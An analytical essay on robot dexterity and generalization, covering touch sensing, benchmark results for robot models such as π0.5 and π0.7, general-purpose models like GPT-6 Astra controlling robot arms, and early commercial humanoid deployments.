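Rodney Brooks thinks companies are collecting the wrong data, in which case more of it won't help. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he notes that Figure and Tesla plan to teach robots manual skills from videos of people. Such videos show how hands move but not what they feel. Even teleoperators get very little sense of touch from the robots they control.

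People who expect video to be enough often cite speech recognition, image labelling and language models, where learning from raw data beat decades of careful design. Brooks replies that the data wasn't raw, because in each case people had spent a long time working out how to record what matters. Speech systems cut sound into short frames and split it into frequency bands, using methods telephone engineers developed to keep speech intelligible. Image systems preserve which pixels are next to each other and look for the same patterns everywhere in a picture, an idea that came from research on the brains of cats and monkeys. Language models receive text already divided into tokens, and writing is a technology for storing language. Nobody has done the same work for touch, which people can't yet store, transmit or replay.

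Brooks then argues that hands depend on touch far more than most people realize. He describes a video from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University, in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. When her fingertips are anaesthetized, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long, although she can still feel with the rest of her hand and sense the forces in her muscles. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, around 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger. Some detect the vibrations of an object starting to slip before a camera could see it move.

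He also thinks robots are learning the wrong thing, because most policies only react to the latest sensor readings. People seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it, so a robot would have to learn both the plan and the adjustments. π0.7 does part of this with its planner, but the planner cannot use touch to change the plan.

Brooks has an interest in the outcome, because his company makes wheeled warehouse robots and investors have asked him why he bothers if humanoids will soon do everything. But the logic of his objection holds whatever his motives. Suppose half of all jar lids are tight and half are loose, and they look the same. A policy that sees only the jar has to choose one strength of grip, and it will be wrong half the time whether it has learned from a thousand jars or a billion. In a scaling law, the missing information raises the error that remains no matter how much data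 developers add.

A robot can often get around this by trying twice. It can turn the lid gently, see that nothing has moved, and grip harder. Its joints also give it a rough sense of force, because an elbow that stops short of its target must have met resistance. Both methods are slower and cruder than fingertips, but the woman in Johansson's experiment did eventually light her match. Neither method helps much when the first mistake can't be undone, such as crushing an egg.

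Robots without a sense of touch have already done some tasks that seem to require one. The inputs described in *EgoScale* are camera images, words and joint positions, yet its robots learned to separate a single card from a tight deck and to work a syringe, though not reliably. Xiaomi's model, which also uses no touch, refilled a printer with paper in 7 of 10 attempts after about ten hours of training on that task. These results count against the strongest version of Brooks's claim, that visual data can't produce dexterity at all, but they don't show that touch is unnecessary. When the *EgoScale* robots learned to unscrew water bottles from a single demonstration, one common failure was an unstable grip after the cap came off, which touch might have prevented. Neither team trained the same model with and without touch sensors, so their work doesn't show how much touch would help.

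Adding touch has not yet solved the problem either. Brooks praises a device from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that fixes a robot hand beside the wearer's own, so its touch sensors record each contact while the wearer controls the fingers. He calls such experiments promising but says none has come close to real dexterity. It is still unclear whether the experiments need better sensors, more recordings or a better method of learning from the recordings.

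Maniformer says its recordings include touch as well as video and movement, though a glove that measures pressure at a few points would capture much less than 17,000 receptors do. If household work needs richer touch data than this, most of the hours recorded so far will be of limited use for delicate tasks, and a forecaster who counts them will expect capable robots too soon.

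## How robot models perform on unfamiliar tasks

Companies record all these hours of physical work so that robots can eventually cope with things the recordings don't show. How well a robot copes depends on what is unfamiliar. Take a robot that has learned to put one white cup in the sink of one kitchen. Six things could then change:

| What is new | Example | What the robot has to do differently |
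|---|---|---|
| Position | The cup stands 20 centimetres further left | Aim a known movement somewhere else |
| Object | A tall glass replaces the cup | Choose a different grip |
| Room | The sink is in someone else's kitchen | Find the sink among other clutter, in other light |
| Instruction | "Put the thing I drank from where I'd wash it" | Work out which known movement the words call for |
| Robot | The arm is longer and heavier | Reach the same result with other joint movements |
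| Task | The cup needs filling from the tap | Combine known movements in a new way, or produce a new one |

Developers use "unseen" and "zero-shot" for all six kinds of change, though a robot that handles one may fail at another. Tests also tend to combine them, since a new home brings new objects in new positions. A new task is the hardest change to define. Filling the cup may only require known movements in a new order, while wringing out a dishcloth may require a movement that isn't in the training data.

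### Small changes to familiar tasks

A robot model can score well on the simulated LIBERO tasks by memorizing them, because researchers usually test it on the same tasks and scenes it trained on, with only slight changes in where the objects lie. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), Zhou, Xu and colleagues varied the objects, their starting positions, the wording of the instructions and the surroundings. Success rates that had been above 90 percent on the standard tasks fell as low as zero.

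When the researchers replaced the target with an unrelated object, the models still made the grasping motion. When they scrambled the instruction into nonsense, the models' movements did not change. These models had apparently learned which movement belongs to which scene and ignored the instructions.

A model can also treat an instruction as only a label for a movement it has learned. Suppose a robot has learned "put the bowl on the plate" and "put the bottle on the rack" at the same table. It needs the instruction to tell the two tasks apart, but it could do this without connecting the word "bowl" to the bowl. If asked to put the bowl on the rack, it would probably carry out one of the two movements it knows. A test that only repeats the original instructions can't distinguish such a robot from one that understands them.

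Changes in appearance also cause failures. *The Colosseum* (Pumacay, Singh and colleagues, 2024) tested older robot policies on 20 simulated tasks while varying 14 features, such as the lighting, the colour of the target and the number of other objects on the table. Changing one feature typically cut success by 30 to 50 percent, and changing many at once cut it by at least 75 percent. Its successor, Colosseum V2, and another benchmark, VLA-GAUGE, also change scenes or the wording of instructions to test whether a model has learned a skill or memorised its training examples.

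These benchmarks are good evidence that a high score in a familiar scene shows very little, but they are weaker evidence about models with much more varied training, so they don't show that every robot model merely memorizes. A model trained on a few dozen tasks in a handful of scenes can get a low error by memorizing them, so its training does little to produce anything more general. A model trained on the same chore in a hundred kitchens can't rely on memorizing a single scene.

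### New homes

π0.5, a model from April 2025, had that kind of training. According to Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), the company used it to control wheeled robots in homes absent from the training data, where they put away dishes, made beds and cleared bedroom floors. In tests of whole chores, the robots completed 83 percent of the steps. In a second test, they had to find objects named in the instruction, including kinds of object that their training data lacked, and move them into a drawer. They succeeded 94 percent of the time.

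The robots did better with the unfamiliar objects, probably because moving something into a drawer is easier than clearing up a room. The difficulty of a task can evidently matter more than whether its objects are new. The company also scored each step separately, which gives higher scores than counting only finished chores. If a chore had five steps, each with an independent 83 percent chance of success, the robot would finish it only 39 percent of the time.

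To find out where these abilities came from, Physical Intelligence trained versions of the model without some of the data:

| Training data | Steps completed in whole chores | Success with unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 83% | 94% |
| Without images and text from the web | 82% | 74% |
| Without the company's earlier recordings of other robots | 67% | 49% |
| Without recordings of stationary robots in many places | 57% | 31% |

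Training on web data made almost no difference to how well the robots did chores, but it helped a lot with unfamiliar objects. This makes sense if web data is mainly useful for identifying objects. Recordings of other robots helped with both. The company had only about 400 hours of recordings from wheeled robots like those in the test, so most of what the test robots learned about other people's homes came from recordings of different kinds of robots.

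The company then varied the number of places in the training data. With about 100 places, π0.5 did nearly as well as a model trained in the test homes. This is the best evidence here that a new room need not be a serious obstacle. The model trained in those homes made about as many mistakes, so most of π0.5's remaining mistakes had little to do with unfamiliarity. But the robots had been trained on these chores elsewhere, and π0.5 was not meant to learn new skills or do delicate work.

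Testing in a few homes also can't reveal everything that might go wrong in millions of them. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes a robot from Fauna Robotics that could walk on almost every surface but not on one rough, high-friction carpet, after which its engineers bought a lot of carpets. Developers can fix such a problem quickly once they know about it, but they tend to find out only when the robot falls over.

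### New instructions

π0.7, the April 2026 model that combines camera images and words with labels and generated pictures of the next goal, did better than its predecessors at following unfamiliar instructions. Ai and colleagues tested it in four kitchens and two bedrooms that it had not seen. In each of 14 scenarios, a robot received three to six instructions in a row, such as to tidy an item away or wipe up a spill, and π0.7 followed them much more reliably than π0.5 or π0.6.

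All three models could pick up a spoon or put it to the left of a fork. π0.7 was clearly better than the other two at more unusual requests, such as picking up "the object I would use to eat soup" or the fruit on the largest plate, and it did better still when the separate world model supplied pictures of the goal. These requests require the same movements as plain ones, so they test understanding rather than skill with the gripper.

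Two further experiments checked whether π0.7 treats instructions as labels. In the training data, robots that cleared a table always put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. The researchers asked for the opposite. A robot that had only learned the usual pattern would still have put the rubbish in the bin. Earlier models struggled to do anything else, but π0.7 did much better. It could also move food from a microwave to a fridge, although its developers had only collected recordings of food being moved from the fridge to the microwave. It needed the goal pictures to do this, so some of the understanding came from the model that draws them.

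Other robot models are weaker in this respect. RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks from several universities, includes arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number. Understanding Robots reports that the best specialized robot models were good at precise work, such as putting tubes in a rack, but could not handle this sort of variation in meaning. The average score therefore depends on how many tasks of each kind the organizers include, so adding a couple could change which model comes first.

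### A new arm

Robots differ in the length of their arms, the weight of their joints and the shape of their grippers, so a movement that works on one may fail on another. Physical Intelligence had recorded people folding laundry with a pair of light robot arms. It had no such recordings for the UR5e, an industrial arm that is longer, much heavier and harder to control precisely. Its model π0.7 still folded towels and T-shirts with two UR5e arms.

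π0.7 used different movements from those in the recordings. Operators of the light arms usually tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table before lifting it, while π0.7 lowered the heavier arms' grippers straight down, which suited those arms better. In recordings of putting a shirt in a bag, one arm held the bag open while the other inserted the shirt. On a robot with a single tall arm, π0.7 dropped the shirt in from above.

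Ai and colleagues compared π0.7's shirt folding with that of ten of the company's most experienced operators, who averaged 375 hours of teleoperation. None had folded a shirt with the heavy arms before, and they got no practice. They succeeded in 80.6 percent of their attempts, compared with 80 percent for π0.7 with goal pictures. The operators were slightly ahead on partial progress, at 90.9 percent against 85.6.

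π0.7's match with the operators is impressive but less exact than it looks. Ten operators made three attempts each, and 24 successes out of 30 would be 80 percent while 25 would be 83.3, so some detail of the scoring must be missing from the reported 80.6 percent. With so few attempts, the operators' true success rate could be anywhere from about 63 to 90 percent. They were new to folding shirts with these arms and would probably have improved with practice, so π0.7 matched only an expert's first attempts at the task.

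### A new task

π0.7 could do some short tasks for which nobody had deliberately collected robot data. It pressed the plunger of a coffee press, scooped rice into a cooker, spun a desk fan and wiped a pair of headphones. Longer tasks were harder, and π0.7 only partly managed to load a sweet potato into an air fryer without step-by-step instructions from a person or a specially trained planner.

Ai and colleagues searched at length through their own recordings to find where the robot had learned about air fryers. They found two in which a robot pushed an air fryer's basket closed or put it on a counter, and some relevant material in DROID, a public collection of recordings of a different robot arm. The base model had presumably also seen many air fryers in pictures and text from the web. None of this showed a robot loading a sweet potato, so π0.7 must have combined what it knew about air fryers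 with general skills in opening, grasping and placing.

The researchers admit that they can't be sure the task was really new. Their data contains so many scenes that a related skill could be in it under another name, or as an incidental part of another job. They argue that recombining old skills is exactly what generalization means, and that users don't care whether a behaviour is truly new. They are right about users, but the distinction matters to a forecaster. If robots can only recombine what is in their data, they will fail at any chore that includes a movement nobody has recorded. Someone has to find out how many chores include such a movement.

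Training on a variety of tasks seems to help a robot model recombine what it has learned when it faces a new task, just as training in a variety of places helps it work in new homes. In one experiment, researchers trained a version of π0.7 without the fifth of the robot data that covered the widest range of tasks, and another without a random fifth. Both versions had the same amount of data, but the first did much worse on new short tasks.

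Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 often succeeds more than 90 percent of the time on tasks in its training data, but only 60 to 80 percent of the time on new tasks, or on known tasks with a robot that hasn't done them before. The longest new tasks took up to five minutes, and the researchers say that just telling the robot to do one of these would not work.

Physical Intelligence also chose the tasks, and any company may prefer to publish the ones its robot can do. To address this problem, X Square, a Chinese robotics company, let evaluators choose 312 tasks for its model WALL-OSS-1.0. The model succeeded 55.1 percent of the time, which matches 172 successes if it attempted each task once. With that many tasks, the figure is fairly precise, with a margin of roughly 5 or 6 points either way. Many robot tests use 25 attempts or fewer, and the margin with 25 is nearly 20 points. But X Square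 ran the test itself, and its evaluators may not have chosen the tasks a household would.

The two models did different tasks, so the lower figure doesn't mean that WALL-OSS-1.0 is worse than π0.7. But the lower figure may be closer to what a buyer would experience, since buyers also choose tasks without asking the developers.

### The Humanoid Olympics

In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, which lists 15 chores that he thought robots could not yet do. He argued that folding laundry suits current techniques unusually well, but that general-purpose robots would need new ones. He therefore chose chores that he expected to force such advances, including using a key, peeling an orange and washing a greasy pan.

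The creator of a set of test chores for humanoid robots told Scientific American that he had expected the hardest to take a year to a year and a half (*He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*). In December, about three months after he set the test, Physical Intelligence reported success on most of the chores. It had further trained its existing model on demonstrations of each chore, with less than nine hours of data for most of them.

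Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports that robots completed ten chores within the rules. Scientific American counts eleven, probably because it includes peeling an orange, which the robot did with a tool the rules didn't allow. The success rate averaged 52 percent, and the robots took roughly four to ten times as long as a person. A similar model without the company's earlier robot training never succeeded, so a few hours of demonstrations were not enough on their own.

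These chores were new to robotics, but not to the robot by the time of the test. That makes the 52 percent a different kind of result from those for unfamiliar homes, arms and tasks:

| Test | What was new to the robot | Result |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, whole chores | Room | 83% of steps |
| π0.5, objects into a drawer | Room and object | 94% |
| π0.7, folding shirts | Robot | 80% |
| π0.7, new tasks or new pairings of task and robot | Task or robot | 60 to 80% |
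| WALL-OSS-1.0, evaluators' choice | Mainly the task | 55.1% |
| Humanoid Olympics | Nothing, after training on each chore | 52% |

The robot that had practised had the lowest success rate because its chores were the hardest. Differences in models' headline success rates mostly reflect how hard their tests were.

Holson says that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might be enough to make the robot fail, and that each step towards generality seems to require about ten times as much data. Epoch AI similarly found in its 2026 assessment of autonomous robots that the best results on harder tasks still depend on training for the specific task. Some chores now need less of this training. By April 2026, π0.7 made peanut butter sandwiches, turned shirts the right way out and drove through a self-closing door about as well as models tuned for each job, though its training data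 included all three tasks.

The results also count against the view that dexterity requires touch. Physical Intelligence's robots had some success at turning a key and spreading peanut butter without the force sensors that Holson had expected both chores to need. Their wrist cameras provide indirect evidence of force by showing the rubber fingertips bending and the knife pressing into the bread. This evidence may not be enough to make the robots reliable.

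These chores mostly did not need new techniques for a demonstration that works half the time, so Holson's forecast was wrong about the method as well as the date. He could still be right that general-purpose robots need them, since those robots would have to do such chores in any home, nearly every time, without hours of training demonstrations for each.

Holson published a harder list in January 2026. *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (GMT8 Press, 2026) reports that a Chinese company, Xingdong Era, has since claimed to beat Physical Intelligence's results at peeling an orange, opening a lock and turning a sock inside out. All three chores come from the first list, so the claim doesn't show that anyone has solved the harder one.

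### Whether the arm or the policy is at fault

Two of the chores that Physical Intelligence's robot failed were physically impossible for it, whatever policy controlled it. Its gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve of a dress shirt, and the robot could not peel an orange without a tool. Xingdong Era says its own robot peeled an orange with its bare hands. If so, it succeeded partly because it had better hands.

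Teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot, offers a more systematic check. If a policy fails at a task but a person succeeds with the same arm and cameras, the equipment isn't the cause of the failure. The comparison is unfair, though, if the operator stands beside the robot and can see things that its cameras can't.

The Physical AI Leaderboard (PhAIL) makes this comparison for the warehouse job of moving items from one bin to another. Positronic, a robotics software company, runs it with a real arm. Each model first learns from demonstrations of the same job, according to Nebius, a cloud company that supports the project, and the evaluators don't know which model they are watching. PhAIL therefore tests how reliably models perform a task they have practised, in which the main new element is how the items are arranged.

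At its launch in March 2026, *Introducing PhAIL* gave these speeds:

| Who moves the items | Items per hour | Share of the speed of bare hands |
|---|---|---|
| A person, with bare hands | 1,331 | 100% |
| A person, through the robot arm | 330 | 25% |
| π0.5, through the robot arm | 64 | 5% |

The person was four times slower using the arm than working by hand, and the model was five times slower still. The arm's limits can't explain the model's slower pace, since a person handled 330 items an hour with the same arm. The person's slowdown is harder to attribute because it combines the limits of the arm with those of the controls.

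The models also needed human help about every four minutes on average, or 120 times in an eight-hour shift, according to *The VLA Reality Check*, a Positronic talk about results from April. Covering the camera mounted away from the arm lowered the score of NVIDIA's GR00T by 22 percentage points but π0.5's by only 6. Two models that do the same job can therefore depend on different cues, which a test with every camera working would not show.

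By late 2026, the best robot model on PhAIL's leaderboard was now faster than human teleoperators, though less reliable, at 71.2 percent compared with their 94.7 percent. The arm can therefore work faster than it did under teleoperation, so at least part of that fourfold loss of speed must have come from the controls.

A fast robot is of limited use to a warehouse if someone has to keep picking up the items it drops. The best model fell 28.8 points short of perfect reliability and the teleoperators only 5.3, so the arm can account for at most a small part of the model's failures. A better gripper might still help, because a more secure hold would keep some of the policy's mistakes from causing failures.

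## General-purpose AI models used to control robots

The robot models in these tests learned movement from recordings of robots or people's hands. In September 2026, researchers found that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released mainly for computer work, could control a robot arm without further training. If general-purpose models can do physical work, developers may need less robot data than they thought, and forecasters could learn something about future robots from progress in language models.

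### How the model moves an arm

Astra controls robots through a harness, the software that turns each of its decisions into a movement. *JustRUA* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes the official harness for RoboDojo, the set of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. Each attempt begins with an instruction and a description of the task and its scoring. Before every decision, the model receives images from the robot's head and wrist cameras and the positions of its joints and grippers. The model then outputs a target position, orientation and opening width for one or both grippers.

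To pick up a cup, the model might send the left gripper to a point 10 centimetres above the handle, check the new images, lower the gripper and close it. A conventional program called a motion planner works out how the joints should move to reach each target. The model's next input includes how far the gripper missed the target, so the model can correct its aim.

Language models directed robots before Astra. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* describes Google's SayCan, a system from April 2022 in which a language model divided a chore into steps such as "obtain a rag". Separate robot software carried out each step, whereas Astra chooses the gripper positions itself.

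A general-purpose model can also write the robot's software. In a pilot study in *VICTR* (2026), Astra wrote a program that sent a two-armed robot 30 gripper targets a second. The researchers then froze the program, and Astra used it to carry out movements lasting one to three seconds, receiving new images after each one.

### Results in simulation

In the first RoboDojo evaluation, *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026), Astra succeeded in 472 of 2,100 attempts. This put it ahead of all 40 specialized policies on the leaderboard at the time, although its lead over the best of them, DM0.5, came from two of the five groups of tasks:

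| Group of tasks | Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |
| Long tasks | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Open tasks | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% |

Without the open tasks, DM0.5 would have led by 23.7 to 20.4 percent. Understanding Robots likewise found that Astra did very well on tasks that need "book smarts" and poorly on delicate ones.

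OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 succeeded in only 0.88 percent of attempts. All-or-nothing scoring can make gradual progress look sudden, but the improvement since GPT-5.5 is hard to attribute to that alone, because the score that gives partial credit also jumped, from 1.13 to 28.97 out of 100. One earlier model is too little to establish a trend, so these results can't show how many years of progress the improvement represents.

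Wang and colleagues suspected that the harness caused much of Astra's weakness at precise work. They changed it step by step and tested each version on the same 111 attempts, which covered all 42 tasks:

| Harness, with each change added to the last | Score out of 100 | Minimum cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Official version | 29.7 | Not given |
| Keep all earlier images | 34.7 | $3.76 |
| Stop each movement after about 0.8 seconds | 38.0 | $4.94 |
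| Add the robot's own grip readings | 39.8 | $5.51 |
| Add estimates of distance | 42.4 | $7.74 |
| Let the model calculate positions in code, and lift the limit of 100 decisions | 50.3 | $12.53 |

Stopping each movement early helped because the planner occasionally swung the arm wildly, and the model could now intervene. Wang and colleagues also found that depth images helped, in a different comparison that used exact distances from the simulator. Asking Astra to reason harder did not raise its score. The researchers chose the changes partly by their effect on these 111 attempts, so the final version would probably score somewhat lower on new ones. Even so, the score rose 20 points without a new model, which shows that a low score can result from the software around the model.

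Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, and announced a RoboDojo success rate of 64.9 percent at the model's highest effort setting, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk. Astra's success rate had reached 43.3 percent with the improved harness. The difference is weak evidence of which model is better at controlling robots unless both used comparable harnesses and attempts.

NVIDIA's study, *Astranomy* (2026), by Yang, Khetan and Zhang, used another simulated test, RoboLab-120. unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊* (2026) reports these results:

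| Controller | Success | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| Astra as an agent, in a continuous session of OpenAI's Codex software | 74.8% | About $36.40 |
| Astra commanding the robot directly | 66.3% | About $1.96 |
| Best specialized model on the leaderboard | 51.0% | Not given |
| NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Nano-Policy | 36.8% | Not given |
| π0.5 | 28.0% | Not given |

NVIDIA did not run the 51.0 percent model itself, so the fairest comparison is with the last two. Even that comparison may favour Astra, because NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* acknowledges that simulated scenes still look less realistic than camera images, which could put a policy trained on real images at a disadvantage. However, *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) also found that, without demonstrations or further training for either model, Astra beat π0.5 in all five sets of tasks compared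 and completed every task that π0.5 did.

### What a success costs

The $36.40 figure is plausible. The agent used 30.9 million tokens per success. Tenten, a site for developers, lists Astra's prices per million tokens as $10 for new input, $1 for input the system has recently processed and $50 for output. If all the tokens were charged at $1 per million, they would cost $30.90, which leaves $5.50 for new input and output. At $10 per million, they would cost $309. The reported cost is therefore possible only if nearly all the tokens were repeated input, which makes sense if the model receives the whole history again at every decision.

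The improved RoboDojo harness gives a similar figure. At $12.53 per attempt and a 43.3 percent success rate, each success costs about $29.

Running Astra as an agent is poor value, based on NVIDIA's figures. If the costs per success include failed attempts, a thousand attempts would produce 748 successes for about $27,200 with the agent and 663 for about $1,300 with direct commands. The 85 additional successes would cost about $305 each. Retrying with direct commands would usually be cheaper, provided the first attempt broke nothing. Even with direct commands, at $1.96 per item, putting 40 dishes in a dishwasher would cost about $78.

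### Which tasks can wait

With direct commands, Astra took an average of 18.56 seconds per response. A controller that acts every 20 milliseconds issues 928 commands in that time. NVIDIA's own smaller models are much closer to the required speed. NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs* describes a 4-billion-parameter version that runs on a robot's onboard computer and controls the robot 15 times a second.

Simulated tests can hide slow responses by pausing the simulation while the model responds. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) describes a 30-second walking test that required 250 responses, averaging 39.86 seconds each. The simulated robot stayed frozen for the roughly two hours and 46 minutes those responses took, whereas a real robot would have fallen over during the first one.

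A delay does little harm if nothing moves while the robot waits, as with cups on a counter, number tiles or parts in a tray. *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) tested simulated tasks in which the robot had to remember what it had seen. Astra succeeded in 737 of 800 attempts, or 92.1 percent, compared with 60.8 percent for the best specialized model on the leaderboard. It averaged only 9.5 responses per attempt. At 18.56 seconds each, that would mean about three minutes of waiting, which might be acceptable for tidying a shelf overnight.

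The delay rules out catching a falling glass or steadying a person on the stairs. It is also a serious problem when the robot has to react to contact, such as a wet plate starting to slip. The Galbot researchers found that Astra struggled to coordinate the fingers of a robot hand even with the simulation paused, so a faster response would not solve everything.

In tests on real robot arms, general-purpose models have succeeded, but slowly. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) describes a physical test of moving items between bins that measures both how often robots succeed and how long each success takes. On its leaderboard, Astra was 64.1 percent reliable, somewhat less than the best specialized model. It achieved 0.45 successes a minute, about a quarter of the 1.83 achieved by people operating the robot remotely.

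Better software can reduce the waiting. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) describes an experiment by Robocurve in which Astra used real robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, with a median time of 16.6 minutes and an average AI cost of $164.34. Robocurve then let Astra adjust the arms' speed and send several commands without waiting for another response. With these changes, it succeeded in all 10 attempts at a cost of $12.72, with a median time of four minutes, which is still 80 seconds per bottle.

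When a model sends several commands at once, the robot moves for longer without looking. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) found that Astra's success rate was about 4 percentage points lower when it always sent four commands at a time than when it sent one, and about 4 points higher when it could choose between one and four. Letting it choose used more than twice as many tokens as always sending four.

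Another solution is to divide the work between Astra and a faster policy. The Galbot researchers used Astra to choose or correct targets and π0.5 to carry out some movements. This hybrid succeeded in 48 percent of attempts on selected RoboDojo tasks. It used 625 million tokens over 50 attempts, compared with 1.13 billion when Astra controlled the robot alone.

A general-purpose model can also write a robot's control program and revise it after failed attempts. HotHardware's *NVIDIA AI Robots Learn To Install Graphics Cards Without Human Help* describes coding agents that did this, testing their programs on real robot arms. A single agent took nearly five hours to master a task, and eight working together took about two hours.

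The resulting robots succeeded 99 percent of the time at fiddly jobs such as fitting graphics cards, but they had up to eight attempts at each step. If the attempts were independent, a 44 percent success rate per attempt would be enough to reach 99 percent, because 1 − 0.56⁸ is about 0.99. The robots used each failure to adjust the next attempt, so their success rate on first attempts could be higher or lower than 44 percent. A factory can allow for retries when a failed attempt doesn't ruin the part.

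### OpenAI's change of plan

In November 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dissolved its separate robotics team. According to the Fortune report *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026), the robotics researchers joined the main research group under Mark Chen. The applied and hardware teams joined the larger Applied organisation, which reports to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

OpenAI describes the reorganization as a commitment to robotics. It says that at the start of 2026 its researchers expected to build on video models such as Sora, which need some implicit understanding of the physical world to produce realistic scenes. Its general-purpose models, including Astra, then proved directly useful for controlling robots, which the company gives as its reason for reorganizing. It is still developing a humanoid, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, hopes to show publicly in 2027.

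If this account is accurate, some of the best-informed people in the field misjudged the effect of their own company's next major model about eight months before its release. They had access to design and development plans that outsiders lacked and knew roughly when the model would be released, but they still failed to predict what it would be able to do with a robot.

The account is also convenient for OpenAI. Shao reports that the company lost $10.9 billion from operations in its latest quarter and had already dropped Sora to free computing power for other work. Cost may therefore have influenced the decision as much as Astra's results did. OpenAI closed an earlier robotics team in 2020, partly because robot data was scarce, and started another in 2024. Its latest change of direction reflects its current expectations, which may also turn out to be wrong.

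Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies the risks of advanced models, noticed the trend when it tested Claude models on several kinds of robot. The combined score rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that preceded Astra, and the team expected future models to do better. A forecaster who had tracked such scores could have predicted further improvement, though probably not that a general-purpose model would top a robotics leaderboard in September.

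Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that OpenAI seems to regard robotics as "no longer a special problem". On this view, a robot is another application of general intelligence, like a programming tool. But Infobae, an Argentine news site that summarizes the interviews, reports that Shi still sees a need for small specialized models, because large ones are slow and need a constant connection to remote servers. Losing that connection could be dangerous if, for example, the robot were carrying a pan of hot oil.

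Russ Tedrake, an MIT professor who runs Walden Robotics, says that AI laboratories lack the experience and data that robotics companies get from machines already working in places such as factories. Pete Florence, a co-founder of Generalist AI, doubts that any current model is certain to dominate robotics in the long run. Both men's companies would suffer if general-purpose models made specialized ones unnecessary, but OpenAI has an equally strong interest in that happening. Tedrake's claim is easier to check because, if he is right, specialized robots will improve faster in the places where they work.

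### What lies beneath the model

Astra's success may not show that transformers alone are enough, because OpenAI has not published the model's architecture. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment but does not describe the network. Latent Space, a publication that had early access to the model, calls it "lightly looped". The term usually means that a network passes its data through some of its layers more than once, which would let it perform more operations in sequence before producing each token. Such a network could still be a transformer, but nobody outside OpenAI can check what else it contains.

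Astra's training data is just as uncertain. NVIDIA did not fine-tune Astra on robot data, but OpenAI may have included robot recordings or simulated robots in its original training. If it did, the results show that a large general-purpose model makes good use of such data. Otherwise, Astra must have learned to control robots from other material, perhaps including 3D modelling, at which it also excels. Only in that case would the results suggest that robots can improve substantially without more robot data.

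The results suggest that a single network does not yet do everything. The RoboDojo harness needs a motion planner, and the improved version also uses a separate network to estimate distances. The Galbot team's humanoid depended on pretrained controllers to coordinate its body. Anthropic found that frontier models could not control a humanoid without a pretrained policy.

Engineers already have motion planners and balance controllers, so the need for these additional parts doesn't show that robots need an undiscovered method. The more worrying failures occur where no reliable conventional controller exists. On November 25, 2026, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis published a test in which nine general-purpose models wrote code for a simulated humanoid while a separate controller kept it balanced. Laurente-Ticong reports that all nine got full marks for finding their way through a warehouse.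 The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, could play a toy piano and scored 71.0 out of 100 overall, compared with 46.1 for GPT-6 Astra.

None of the nine models put any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed only five dishes in the rack. Whenever a robot lifted a box onto a shelf, it pressed the box between its palms without closing its fingers. The models may have lacked practice with this hand, or they may need a fast learned policy for grasping, as in the hybrids with π0.5. Repeating the test with the models directing such a policy would help distinguish between these explanations.

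## What robots do at work, and when general-purpose ones are expected

A robot that gets five dishes into a rack in 90 attempts is too unreliable for a business to pay for. The jobs humanoid robots do today are much simpler, mostly moving one kind of object from one place to another.

### Robots with jobs

Digit, a two-legged robot from the Oregon company Agility Robotics, has one of the best-documented jobs. At a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, it lifts plastic totes off small mobile robots and puts them on a conveyor. GXO, the logistics company that runs the warehouse, says Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes there (MoveTheNeedle.news, *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand*, 2026). GXO began testing the robot in late 2023 and signed a commercial contract in June 2024. GeekWire lists other users, including the car-parts maker Schaeffler, Toyota's Canadian manufacturing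 arm and the online retailer Mercado Libre.

Agility says its robots have worked more than 65,000 hours at nine sites (Crowe, 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*). If the Georgia site accounts for a ninth of those hours, Digit moved about 14 totes an hour there, which is implausibly slow for a conveyor. More probably, the tote count is out of date, the hours include a lot of waiting, or Georgia's share of the hours is smaller. Neither figure shows how fast the robot works or how often someone has to help it.

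Agility joined the Nasdaq stock exchange on November 5, 2026, and had to file its accounts with the US financial regulator. Its revenue in 2025 was $1.8 million. About 64 percent came from related parties, meaning people or companies with ties to Agility, and more than half reportedly came from the sale of five robots to one of its investors, according to da Costa's *A Humanoid Robot Company Just Hit Wall Street*. In the first half of 2026, revenue was only $174,000, according to Infobae's *Agility debutó en la bolsa como la primera empresa de robots humanoides* (2026). Agility plans to charge $8,500 a month for its next model, Digit 5. At that price, $174,000 would rent three or four robots for six months.

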